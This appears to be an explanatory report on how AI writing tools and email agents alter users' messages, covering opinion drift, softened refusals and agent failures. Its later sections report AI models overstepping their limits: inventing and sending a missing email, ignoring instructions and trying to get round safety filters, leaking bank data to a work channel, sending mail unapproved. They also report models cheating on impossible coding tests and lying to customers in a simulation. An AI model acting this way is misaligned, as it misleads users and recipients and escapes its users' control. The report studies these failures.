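Seeming confident and well educated on paper would matter little if readers ignored it. To find out whether they act on such impressions, Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game. In each of four rounds, the reader saw a paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to give to the author. The researchers told readers that the author would receive three times that amount and could choose how much to return. Giving more therefore meant trusting the author more. (In fact no author took part, and the readers got back a fixed one and a half times what they had given.)

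Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. The researchers had taken half the paragraphs from the pairs in which the AI version changed readers' impressions least, and half from the pairs in which it changed them most. The AI-assisted writers' advantage was only 0.58p in the low-distortion pairs, but 2.49p in the high-distortion pairs.

A similar pattern appeared when 7,996 other readers rated their agreement with political proposals on a 100-point scale, before and after reading a paragraph about them. AI-assisted text moved readers 1.41 points further towards its position than human-written text did. This advantage was 2.87 points when distortion was high and not significant when distortion was low.

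Röttger and colleagues take this to suggest that the distortion itself produces the extra trust and persuasion. That is plausible, but they did not assign distortion at random. They picked the pairs with the widest gaps between the two ratings, and a gap can be wide because the person wrote a poor paragraph that almost any competent text might have beaten. The results do show that the AI versions that departed furthest from the writers' own also helped the writers most.

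Users may have little reason to complain about drift, since it can make strangers trust them more. Recipients have more reason to object, because they relied on a less accurate impression of them. The trust game doesn't show whether the extra trust was misplaced, because no real author had the chance to keep the money.

### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They assigned 45 at random to write alone. The other 55 could use a chatbot running OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini however they liked, or not at all.

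Twelve of the 55 refused to use the AI for the essay. Another 16 used it lightly, mostly for information or advice, and wrote most of the text themselves. The researchers counted someone as a light user if they reported that the AI had generated less than 40% of the text and their chat log supported this. The other 27 were heavy users.

Another model, gpt-4o, then sorted the essays by whether they argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30% to 51% of essays, for example, would be about that size.

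The comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomised, because participants were randomly given access to the chatbot but chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness, or little wish to write an essay, might have relied heavily on the chatbot but might also have written a neutral essay without it. The researchers sorted people into heavy and light users before analysing the results, which guards against choosing the groups to fit the findings but doesn't make the groups alike. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 would have kept the benefit of randomisation, although including people who ignored the chatbot would have made any effect look smaller.

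The published transcripts make the cause harder to identify. One heavy user first asked the chatbot for ideas and got a list of ten, then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The resulting essay counts as balanced, but the user had asked for balance by then. Another user put the essay question straight to the chatbot, which answered with a "subjective perspective" and an "objective perspective", and the user then had it write a paragraph on each. Neither user gave the chatbot a clear opinion to blur, and it may instead have kept them from forming one.

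Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. As in Röttger's study, people accepted text that they could tell was unlike them.

### Revising what students had already written

Those participants may just have been in a hurry. To see how models change text that someone has already written, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

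The students mostly made small changes, which took their essays in different directions. The models made much larger changes and moved the essays in the same direction, according to an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. They also replaced far more of the vocabulary and, when asked for a general revision, cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, including many uses of "I".

Some revisions changed the student's conclusions, even when the prompt asked the model to revise for grammar. One student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It still concluded that America was not ready, which now made little sense, and added that this would remain true until the country could introduce the cars efficiently.

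Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed conclusions in this way, but they give examples, not a count. The results also depend on the prompts. The instruction they label "minimal" told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which asks for more than minimal edits. The grammar prompt was narrower, but the model usually received it together with the expert's comments, many of which were about content. Without those comments, the grammar edits changed the meaning only about a third as much for two of the models. A user who asks only for spelling and grammar corrections probably runs a much smaller risk than the main finding suggests.

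The researchers also looked for similar changes in professional writing. They compared peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, choosing papers with one review that detection software classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and said less about how clearly the papers were written. This is weak evidence of drift because nobody knows what the people who submitted those reviews thought of the papers, and lenient or hurried reviewers might also be more likely to use AI.

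### More extreme or more neutral?

AI made people seem more extreme in Röttger's study and more neutral in the essay trial. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models were given. Röttger's writers always supplied a position, as a number, a list of reasons or a paragraph, and the model argued for it more forcefully than they did. The essay writers had only a question, and some asked the chatbot about it before taking a side. Chatbots tend to answer an open question about money and happiness with considerations on both sides.

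The measures differ as well. Röttger's readers placed each writer on a scale, and the researchers calculated the writers' average distance from the middle. Abdulhai's team counted essays in three categories. The average distance and the number of neutral texts can rise together. For example, four writers might be at 60 on a 100-point scale and six at 75. If AI moves the four to 50 and the six to 90, there are more neutral texts, but the average distance from the middle grows from 19 points to 24.

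Röttger and colleagues' result is more secure than the essay trial's because they compared each AI paragraph with one that the same person had written on the same proposal. The essay trial compared different people, and the heavy users may have been less opinionated to begin with.

A model's own leanings can also make some people sound more extreme and others more moderate. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. On most topics, the models pushed posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. One feminist wrote wryly that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly. Llama 3.1 rewrote this as a proud declaration that speaking up for equality made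 her "unapologetically beautiful".

Tsirtsis and colleagues also describe this pull with an equation. If *x* is the user's opinion, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), the AI's version expresses the opinion *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the user's opinion. If *m* = 0.7 and *ν* = 0.8, an opinion of 0.6 becomes 0.66, which is more strongly in favour. An opinion of 0.2 becomes 0.38, which is still opposed but milder. An opinion of 0.4 becomes 0.52, so it crosses from against to in favour.

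A political lean can't fully explain Röttger's result. His proposals were balanced between left and right, so a lean in one direction should have softened about as many opinions as it hardened. The models must also have tended to argue harder for whichever side they were given.

### Do newer models do better?

Both main studies used models from 2024 and 2025. The most similar tests of newer models use different designs, so they can show whether the same kind of problem persists but not whether the original figures still hold.

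The models Tsirtsis and colleagues tested included OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which is newer than any in the two main studies. It reversed the user's position less often than most of the others. When it improved posts opposed to feminism, 18.8% came out in favour, compared with 60.8% for gemma-3-12b, one of Google's small open models. Fewer than 1% of the feminist posts it improved came out opposed. Software judged which side each post was on, so some apparent reversals may be classification errors. Reranking like Röttger's would not reliably catch a real reversal, because it measures only how far a text is from neutral.

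The researchers left these reversals out of their main analysis, reasoning that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their views. That is reasonable when users read the post first, but when an agent sends it autonomously, nobody can stop it.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models change how certain a claim sounds when they reword it. The models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports, or rewrote them as news or for patients. Most models increased certainty more often than they reduced it, and larger and newer models were not consistently better. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of them, more often making them sound surer. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, more often making them sound less sure. When paraphrasing the medical sentences, both models changed certainty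 less often but mostly increased it.

Instructions helped somewhat more here than in Röttger's study. Belem and colleagues told smaller models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty. The share of rewritten news sentences with an altered degree of certainty fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases no longer clearly outnumbered decreases. The prompt had largely balanced the errors against each other, which improves the average but doesn't help a person whose message is wrong.

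### From political paragraphs to personal messages

On the project's website, Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that their findings may extend to other kinds of writing and communication. Some probably do. Personal messages are full of small hedges, and the experiments give good reason to think models handle hedges badly. If a user types "tell Dana I probably can't do Thursday" and the agent writes "I won't be able to make it on Thursday", Dana may give the slot to someone else. A user skimming the draft could easily miss that "probably" is gone, because the message is still about not coming on Thursday.

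The essay trial suggests a different risk when the brief contains no position. An agent told to "reply to Sam about the proposal" might write something balanced and appreciative when the user, if asked, would have said no. The user might then approve it because it reads well, just as the heavy users were satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them. This is a guess, since nobody in these studies wrote to a colleague, but the risk is a good reason for an agent to ask "do you want to accept?" before drafting.

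Other findings apply less well to agents. Röttger's readers knew nothing about the writers, so a confident tone could shape their whole impression. Dana knows the user, so she may discount an unusually polished message or wonder why the user has become so formal. An agent can also draw on the user's old emails, which Röttger's models didn't have. Distortion was lower with full paragraphs, which suggests that having the user's wording helps, but those paragraphs were about the topic being written up, and old emails often are about something else.

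Most importantly, a paragraph about vaccination contains no appointments or promises. Röttger's writers mostly failed to correct changes in how they came across, which are spread over a whole text. An invented promise such as "I'll send you the draft by Wednesday" is a single sentence with a date in it, and a user who reads it may well object at once. The 23% edit rate is therefore a poor guide to how many users would let an invented promise through when reviewing a message, though a better guide to how many would let the removal of "probably" through.

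## Workplace emails that come out warmer and more formal

An email can keep every fact its writer wanted and still be warmer, more polite or less definite than they meant. A little extra warmth may do no harm, but a recipient who reads a refusal as a "perhaps" will act on the wrong message. Email software has tended towards friendly wording for about ten years, since before it could write whole messages.

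### Smart Reply and its friendly suggestions

By 2016, Google's Smart Reply was helping to write 10% of the replies that people sent from phones in the company's Inbox app. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe how the system chose the three short answers it offered:

1. One model estimated whether an email was likely to get a quick reply. The system offered suggestions for about 11% of messages.
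2. Another model, trained on emails and the replies to them, scored candidate replies by how likely a person would be to send each one.
3. The candidates came from a prepared list of common sentences. Google's engineers designed the list to keep out bad grammar, slang such as "yup, got it thx" and hostile replies such as "Leave me alone".
4. The system skipped any reply that meant the same as one it had already picked.

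After the system penalized very generic answers, its top ten candidate replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" were all versions of yes. Kannan and colleagues thought that positive replies might be more common in email, and that people who want to say no might prefer less direct wording. To give users a real choice, they made the system search again among negative replies whenever the leading suggestions were positive and none was negative. The best negative reply became the third suggestion, which for this question was "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow."

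Of the ten best candidates for turning down the meeting, seven softened the refusal by beginning with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", and only one was a plain "No, I can't." Some of this reflects how people write emails, but the engineers had also decided which sentences were suitable for a Google product to suggest.

### How suggested replies changed conversations

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how such suggestions affect both people in a conversation. They asked 219 pairs of online workers to agree by text chat on three ways their work platform could better handle unfairly rejected work. They randomly assigned each person to have Google's suggested replies or not, and nobody knew whether a message they received was a suggested reply.

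The more a partner used the suggestions, the more cooperative they seemed to the other person, who also felt closer to them. The researchers estimated this from who happened to have the suggestions available, so the result isn't just due to friendlier people using them more. But people gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using suggestions, and they weren't good at guessing who did.

In a second experiment, 291 pairs chatted using Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative ones or none. The negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's or the positive ones did. Google's suggestions had about the same effect as the positive ones, but they didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions did.

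The two experiments gave different results on whether the tone spreads to what people type themselves. In the first, a partner's use of suggestions made the other person's own typed messages more positive. In the second, the differences almost disappeared when the researchers left out the suggested messages. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reports that an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues also found no spread. With short suggestions, users still typed most of the conversation themselves, whereas an agent that writes from a short instruction sets the tone of the whole message.

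### What email assistants do now

Suggested Replies, the successor to Smart Reply, drafts an answer in the user's style for the user to approve (Google, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). In November 2026, Google began turning on "Help me write" by default for all adult users of its office software (Alamo, 2026, *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*). According to internal Google figures published by Fortune (2026), 70% of the tool's business users took its suggestion.

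Until July 2026, users could revise these drafts only with preset options such as Polish, Formalize and Shorten. Shortening an email may make it sound blunter, but none of these three options let users ask for a firmer one. Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced that users could type their own instructions, so someone who notices that a refusal sounds weak can ask for a firmer version.

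The tone of a user's instruction is a poor guide to the tone they want in the email. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how people address AI in 250,000 conversations and found that 81.5% were blunt, with terse commands and no softening. Someone who types "tell Sam no" is probably saving time and may not want to be so terse with Sam. An agent that copied the tone of its instructions would offend a lot of people, so it has to add some politeness without knowing how much.

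### Five difficult emails

Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, studied what happens when models write whole emails. They built a game, HR Simulator, in which the player works in human resources at a fictional AI company. A colleague called Brittany sends the player five tasks:

1. Refuse a private office to Sam, a valued new engineer. The company gives offices only to managers at level 4 and above, and Sam is joining at level 3.
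2. Get Emily and Mark, who have fallen out over an advertisement, to work together again.
3. Persuade Dave, who has a new baby and took the job on the understanding that he could work from home, to come in three days a week.
4. Find out why Adam, a reliable engineer of ten years' standing, is unhappy. The real cause is a clash with his younger colleagues' way of working, but he hasn't realised this.
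5. Tell Jake, a laid-off engineer whose father is a major investor, that he can come back if he shows he understands what went wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered as the recipients, then judged whether the email had achieved its goal. For Adam and Jake, it also made up what happened afterwards.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the emails from 1 to 7 for empathy, formality and tact. Empathy meant trying to understand and help the recipient. Tact meant getting the message across without saying too much or causing trouble later, and its definition changed with the task. Mentioning Sam's higher salary while refusing him an office counted as tactless, and so did an overly soft or apologetic tone with Jake, because it played down his mistake. Two people checked the empathy and formality scores, but on only four emails.

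The researchers collected more than 600 emails. The models' emails were mostly warm and formal, while people's varied far more. On average, people passed 23.5% of the time. The best models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, passed 54% and 48% of the time, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed only 22% to 28% of the time, so a warm, formal style evidently wasn't enough to pass.

The human score probably understates what a careful professional would achieve. One player answered Sam's request with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem", and the researchers think some curt emails came from players who were annoyed at failing repeatedly. The models may also have benefited from writing longer emails. When Nguyen and colleagues limited the models to the length of human emails, Kimi K2's pass rate fell to 30% and Qwen 3's to 14%. They report a 6% human pass rate in that comparison but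 don't explain why it is so much lower than 23.5%, so it is unclear how much of the models' lead came from length.

### What happened when models rewrote people's emails

Models usually improved the emails people drafted. For Sam's request, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku each passed about 40% of the time when writing alone, but almost always when rewriting a person's draft. Among the stronger models, rewriting a draft instead of writing alone gained Kimi K2 25 percentage points on the quarrel between Emily and Mark, and Qwen 3 55 points on Adam's case. When other models judged the emails, rewrites still generally beat people's unaided emails, but they didn't always beat what the model wrote alone.

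Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people's drafts had too little tact for GPT-4o and some models' own emails had too much, while the rewrites came out in between. If so, the rewrites worked partly because they kept some of the person's directness.

The rewrites moved towards the warm, formal tone that models use when writing on their own. The further a draft was from that style, the more the model changed it. Users who write bluntly, whether from habit or on purpose, can therefore expect the biggest changes.

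The researchers also asked a small open model, Qwen 3 30B, to rewrite AI-written emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality. It failed unless the prompt included examples of curt emails written by people.

Perplexity scores support the same conclusion. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible at each step, so text in a familiar style scores low. The model's attempts at curt emails scored about 2.4, while people's curt emails scored 39, or 10.8 after the model was given examples. People's other emails scored about 16.

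This result comes from one small model, and larger ones may do better. Some of the human emails were also ones an assistant shouldn't imitate, including one that threatened to kill Jake. But the result suggests that telling an agent to "be blunt" may not be enough, and that a user who wants a curt email would do better to supply one as an example.

### How a "no" becomes a "perhaps"

One player told Dave that the firm was "a very rigid company" and that it applied its policies regardless of special circumstances like his. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version congratulated him on his newborn son, acknowledged that balancing work and family can be hard, and said it wanted "to discuss our upcoming workplace changes". Removing the rudeness did no harm, but the invitation to discuss the changes suggests that the company might make an exception for Dave, which the player had ruled out.

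The same thing can happen phrase by phrase. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Tell Sam no private office, and that's final", and the agent writes:

"Thank you so much for raising this. I completely understand how important privacy is to you. Unfortunately, we aren't able to offer you a private office at this time. I'd be happy to explore other options, and we can revisit this as your role develops."

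| Phrase | What it adds | Is the refusal still final? |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you so much for raising this" | Courtesy | Yes |
| "I completely understand how important privacy is to you" | Sympathy, and a hint that the request was reasonable | Yes |
| "Unfortunately, we aren't able to" | Regret; a decision now sounds like an inability | Yes, though Sam may look for a way round the obstacle |
| "at this time" | A time limit | No |
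| "I'd be happy to explore other options" | An offer | Yes, but the user now owes Sam a conversation |
| "we can revisit this as your role develops" | A promise to reconsider | No |

A useful test is whether Sam would do anything differently after reading the softer version. The thanks and the sympathy may make him feel better about the refusal, but he will still stop asking. The phrases "at this time" and "we can revisit this" change the content of the message as well as its tone, because he could reasonably ask again in six months and quote the email.

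Whether an email is faithful also depends on what the user meant. In the game, Brittany herself asks for a warm email and says the company can't offer Sam an office "at this time". Since the policy gives offices to managers at level 4, Sam might earn one later. An email that repeats "at this time" is therefore faithful to her brief, but the phrase would be drift if she had said "that's final".

Writers also soften a refusal by offering something. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, criticised one email to Sam for implying that he might qualify for an office in future and for mentioning "Flex Fridays", a perk that isn't in Brittany's instructions. Another email, to Dave, suggested a private room with a crib. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who wrote these two emails, though AI had written or rewritten most of those that the judges compared. Because offering something is an easy way to be kind,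 an agent that tries to sound kind may make a commitment unintentionally.

### Does softening get results?

An obvious defence of softening is that it helps the user. Sam's employer wants him to accept the decision and stay enthusiastic, and a kinder email may achieve this better than the one they would have written. On this view, an agent that reproduced the user's bad mood would serve them poorly.

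HR Simulator supports this less than its pass rates suggest. The reader and the judge were both models, and the game's instructions favoured empathy. GPT-4o, playing Mark, was told to make peace if the email explained Emily's side and tried to understand his. The judge also assessed whether the email succeeded at Brittany's task, so a rewrite could pass while saying something the original writer would have rejected. A model's reaction does matter if Sam has his own assistant read his mail, but Sam is the one the decision affects.

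*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence because it used human readers. The study drew on posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra took replies that blamed the poster and rewrote them to acknowledge the poster's point of view and sound less harsh. It kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases.

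The researchers then had 200 people compare original replies with softer rewrites that still blamed the poster. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals, and they thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Readers who agreed that the poster was in the wrong also liked the rewrites. When a model had written the original reply, the rewrite scored only 0.13 points higher. The model's replies were already much gentler than the human ones, so most of the benefit may come from removing harshness. An agent that makes a polite email even warmer may therefore gain the user very little.

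These readers were onlookers, and nobody had told them they were in the wrong. Someone who receives a softened refusal may react differently, particularly if they suspect that AI wrote the sympathetic words. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites research suggesting that recipients can find AI-generated apologies hollow.

Complaints are a harder test of the defence, because the user may want to sound angry. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that strong wording may be the only way to get through to a bureaucratic company. But in a study by Shin and Kim (2023), complaints that were probably AI-written won compensation from firms' human staff more often than others did. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the rates as 56% and 37%, while *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives them as 42.9% and 36.4%. People who used AI may also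 have had stronger cases. In a follow-up experiment, though, having ChatGPT rewrite real complaints raised readers' ratings of the chance of compensation from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. The AI versions were more coherent and readable as well as more polite, so politeness may not explain the increase.

An angry complaint can still end in a settlement. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) analysed disputes between buyers and sellers, where the buyers usually started out much angrier than the sellers. When sellers stayed calm, the buyers' anger faded and the two sides tended to settle. When one side answered anger with anger, the dispute could escalate and end without a settlement. Softening an email may therefore help a user replying to an angry message more than one sending the first complaint.

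Keeping a complaint's substance matters more than keeping its tone. Suppose a user types "third time they've lost my parcel, refund by Friday or I dispute the charge", and the agent writes that the user would appreciate some help with a recent delivery issue. The email leaves out the anger, but it also leaves out the two earlier losses, the deadline and the threat. The agent could have included all three in a civil email.

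If an AI system handles the complaint, the missing facts are likely to hurt the user more than the change of tone. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had three AI systems decide consumer complaints that models had rewritten in different styles. Relevant facts affected the decisions 49 to 387 times more strongly than style did. The styles imitated people of different ages, education and social class, so this wasn't a direct test of anger. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve every fact, but two other models checked a sample of the rewrites for changes that could affect the decision. One found such changes in 3.3% of the sample and the other in 11.7%.

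AI rewriting can weaken or strengthen the emotion in a text. The British writers in Röttger's study seemed less angry with AI help, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' revisions of the self-driving car essays roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) gives examples of both effects. Apple's friendly setting turned "I am feeling grouchy" into feeling "a little grumpy", while a more formal rewrite turned "I felt anger" into "I experienced intense anger". A user who asks only for a more professional tone could end up sounding angrier.

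Even if softening usually works, some users want something other than a pleased recipient. A manager who warns an employee about lateness may need a record showing that the warning was serious, and a friendly note about "touching base on timings" wouldn't show that. A user may also just want to tell a former business partner how angry they are. The agent can point out that a calmer email might work better, but it shouldn't send one without telling the user.

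### Deciding first and softening afterwards

Isley and colleagues also found that whether asking for warmth changes a model's answer depends on how the developer asks. They had models judge the same conflicts twice, once as the poster told them and once in a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means that, on balance, the model blamed the poster equally in both, and a higher score means it was more lenient when the poster told the story. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so its verdicts had become kinder as well as its wording. When it instead wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone, the replies became much more receptive but the score barely moved, to 0.48.

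An agent could write to Sam in the same way, first stating the decision in one plain sentence, "You will not get a private office, and this is final", and then adding courtesy around it. It would check before sending that the email still gives the same answer. Isley's models only had to preserve a verdict about who was to blame, and keeping "final" distinct from "not yet" may be harder. The method also depends on the agent knowing that the decision is final. If the user typed only "tell Sam no", the agent should leave out "at this time" and any offer to revisit the decision, since these would be hard to take back.

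## Agents that invented a message, chose the wrong recipients or revealed too much

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes tests in which some tasks asked the model to forward an email that wasn't in the user's inbox. Sometimes the model wrote the email itself, from made-up information, and sent it. This is more extreme than softening "tell Sam no", where the agent starts from a decision the user made.

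Inventing a forwarded email can do more damage than inventing an excuse, because forwarding passes on someone else's words. Suppose a user types "forward Priya's quote to Dana", but Priya never sent one, and the agent writes a message from Priya offering to do the job for £4,200. Dana now believes Priya has named a price. In Goffman's terms, Priya is the principal of a forwarded email, so the agent has made an offer in the name of someone who never instructed it. The user might also miss the mistake when reviewing the message, because they expected the inbox to contain an email much like this one.

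### How Anthropic tested the model

In these tests, the model used a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The researchers altered each task so that the model couldn't complete it in the intended way. They also planted an obviously unwanted shortcut, such as login details that would get the model past a sign-in page.

They then measured whether the model took the planted shortcut, and whether it worked around the problem, without asking anyone, in some other way that the user probably hadn't intended. Anthropic calls the second behaviour "over-eagerness", and writing the missing email was an example.

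Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it was over-eager more often than earlier models. Some tasks had a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that explicitly encouraged over-eager behaviour, and others had one that discouraged it. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 was over-eager even when the prompt discouraged it.

In another case, a task required the model to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, so the model created the repository and then an issue to tag. It also often ran code to get past broken web pages, despite instructions to use only what was on the screen.

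Anthropic saw each of these examples under at least one of the system prompts, but doesn't say which, so the model may have invented emails only when a prompt encouraged it to work around problems. The tasks were also impossible by design, so the results can't show how often an agent invents an email in ordinary use. But people do ask for emails that aren't there, because they deleted them, misremember who sent them or received them at another address. Anthropic's staff had also noticed over-eager behaviour when they tried the model. The company decided the problem needed more work but wasn't serious enough to affect the release.

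### Why would a model write the missing email?

A user who asks an agent to forward an email assumes that the email exists, so the instruction gives the agent little excuse for inventing one. If the agent searches and finds nothing, the only faithful response is to tell the user.

Anthropic's review of the model's training suggests one reason it might carry on anyway. Versions of Opus 4.6 that were still in training sometimes made things up, especially when a simulated user seemed to expect the model to have seen something that was missing. A user who types "forward Priya's quote" expects the quote to be in the inbox. If the finished model still does this, that expectation makes it more likely to invent an email when the quote isn't there.

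Instructions seem to work better when they tell the model what to do instead. In a similar test with impossible coding problems, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions. That fell to 23% when a prompt told it not to write code just to pass the tests and to say so if the task was unreasonable. The same prompt reduced cheating by Opus 4.5 from 55% to 35%. Perhaps a model told only what to avoid still tries to finish the task, while permission to report a problem gives it an acceptable alternative. If so, adding "tell me if you can't find it" to a brief would work better than adding "don't overstep". Anthropic didn't compare these two kinds of instruction, and coding problems differ from email in many ways.

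### Later Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same month. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrives with smarter search and coding skills*, the company found that the model had "significantly higher rates" of over-eagerness than all its predecessors.

The same article also reports false messages in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes lied to suppliers, and Opus 4.6 in extreme cases deliberately lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic noted that older models such as Sonnet 4.5 had been far less aggressive. A model that lies about a refund is presumably protecting the business's profits, rather than finishing a task it can't finish honestly, as when it writes a missing email. A broad goal, such as running a shop well, may give an agent reasons to mislead recipients that an instruction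 like "tell Dana I can't do Thursday" does not.

There have been some signs of improvement since then. *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results, reports that when a prompt encouraged hacking, the "hacking" rates for computer use were 40.0% for Opus 4.6, 39.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 24.6% for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.6's rate was almost as high under a neutral prompt, at 34.5%. However, "hacking" may refer here to using the planted shortcuts, in which case a lower rate isn't direct evidence of fewer invented emails.

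By July 2026, Anthropic was also publishing evidence from real use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, while monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was always trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

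That rate can't be compared with the earlier ones, because most ordinary work contains no impossible step. It also counts attempts to get past technical barriers, and an agent with permission to send email faces no such barrier when it sends a false one. Opus 5 did better than earlier models in Anthropic's broad audit of behaviour, but it made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 and surprisingly often sounded confident about answers it was unsure of. A model with that weakness might still tell Dana what Priya charges without being sure.

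### The right report in the wrong channel

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to act as his personal finance chief. Mac gave the agent read-only access to his own bank accounts and asked for a monthly report. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents called "My Personal Exec Team".

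On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report in the "Exec-team" channel of Mac's company Slack, where colleagues could see his own bank balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. His head of product messaged him, thinking he had meant to post the company's balance.

Heaton, a technology adviser, retells Mac's account from Business Insider. Mac is a good witness to what appeared in the channel, and people rarely make up such embarrassing stories about themselves. The explanation for the mistake is less certain but plausible, given the similar names. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and his agents all shared connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) identifies the product as Grok Bot and reports that the agents shared one cloud computer.

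Read-only access was a sensible precaution against the agent moving money, but it did not limit where the agent could send what it had read. The finance agent could reach the company's Slack only because Mac had connected Slack for a different agent. Heaton points out that a business should worry more about the reverse, where an employee's personal agent can reach the company's information.

xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertised agents that work across a user's apps and "only come back when something needs your approval". This relies on the agent to recognise when it needs approval, and an agent that has mistaken a company channel for its user's private chat has no reason to ask.

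The report's text matched Mac's instruction, with nothing added, omitted or altered, and Mac would probably have approved it if he had seen only the words. Users can catch this kind of mistake only if the agent shows them who will read the message as well as its text.

The choice of recipients can also reveal information by itself. In July 2026, ChatGPT reportedly put three lawyers in a single thread when a user wanted a quote from each. Even if the wording was exactly what the user wanted, each lawyer could see that the user was asking two others and who they were. That might encourage a lawyer to quote a lower price or put less effort into the reply. Some users would be happy for the lawyers to know about each other, but separate emails are safer when the user hasn't specified, because the user can still tell the lawyers later but can't undo the disclosure once it's made.

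### Emails that nobody approved

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was testing the invitation-only assistant Instinct when it "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". She then cut off its access to her email. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that the company behind Instinct later told the Wall Street Journal it was taking testers' concerns seriously. The AI Downside is an anonymous blog that campaigns on such problems, but it quotes Stanton's public post, and SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* also mentions the email.

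Stanton reported one email, but a summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, says that Instinct sent "emails" without consent. The summary is labelled as AI-generated. The plural makes the product look worse than her account does, and it is the kind of small alteration that agents make when they write for users.

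Stanton had no complaint about what the email said, but she wrote that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero". The email was harmless, but it showed her that Instinct could send without asking, and she had no way of knowing whether the next one would be harmless too. An assistant that gets almost all emails right may still not be worth having if the user must keep checking the sent folder.

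Her account leaves out what she had asked Instinct to do. It could reasonably have treated a routine reply as part of the job if she had told it to deal with her inbox, but not if she had asked only for a summary. Either way, she expected it to check with her first, and an agent's settings usually determine whether it has to, rather than the individual instruction.

A more alarming story from September 2026 has much weaker evidence. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026) describes screenshots in which ChatGPT appears to tell a user that it searched their connected Gmail account and emailed the FBI. The screenshots came from a Reddit discussion, and Katie Miller shared them on X, saying ChatGPT had done this without a prompt. Her post got more than 8.2 million views. IBTimes UK found no independent evidence that ChatGPT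 had sent the email.

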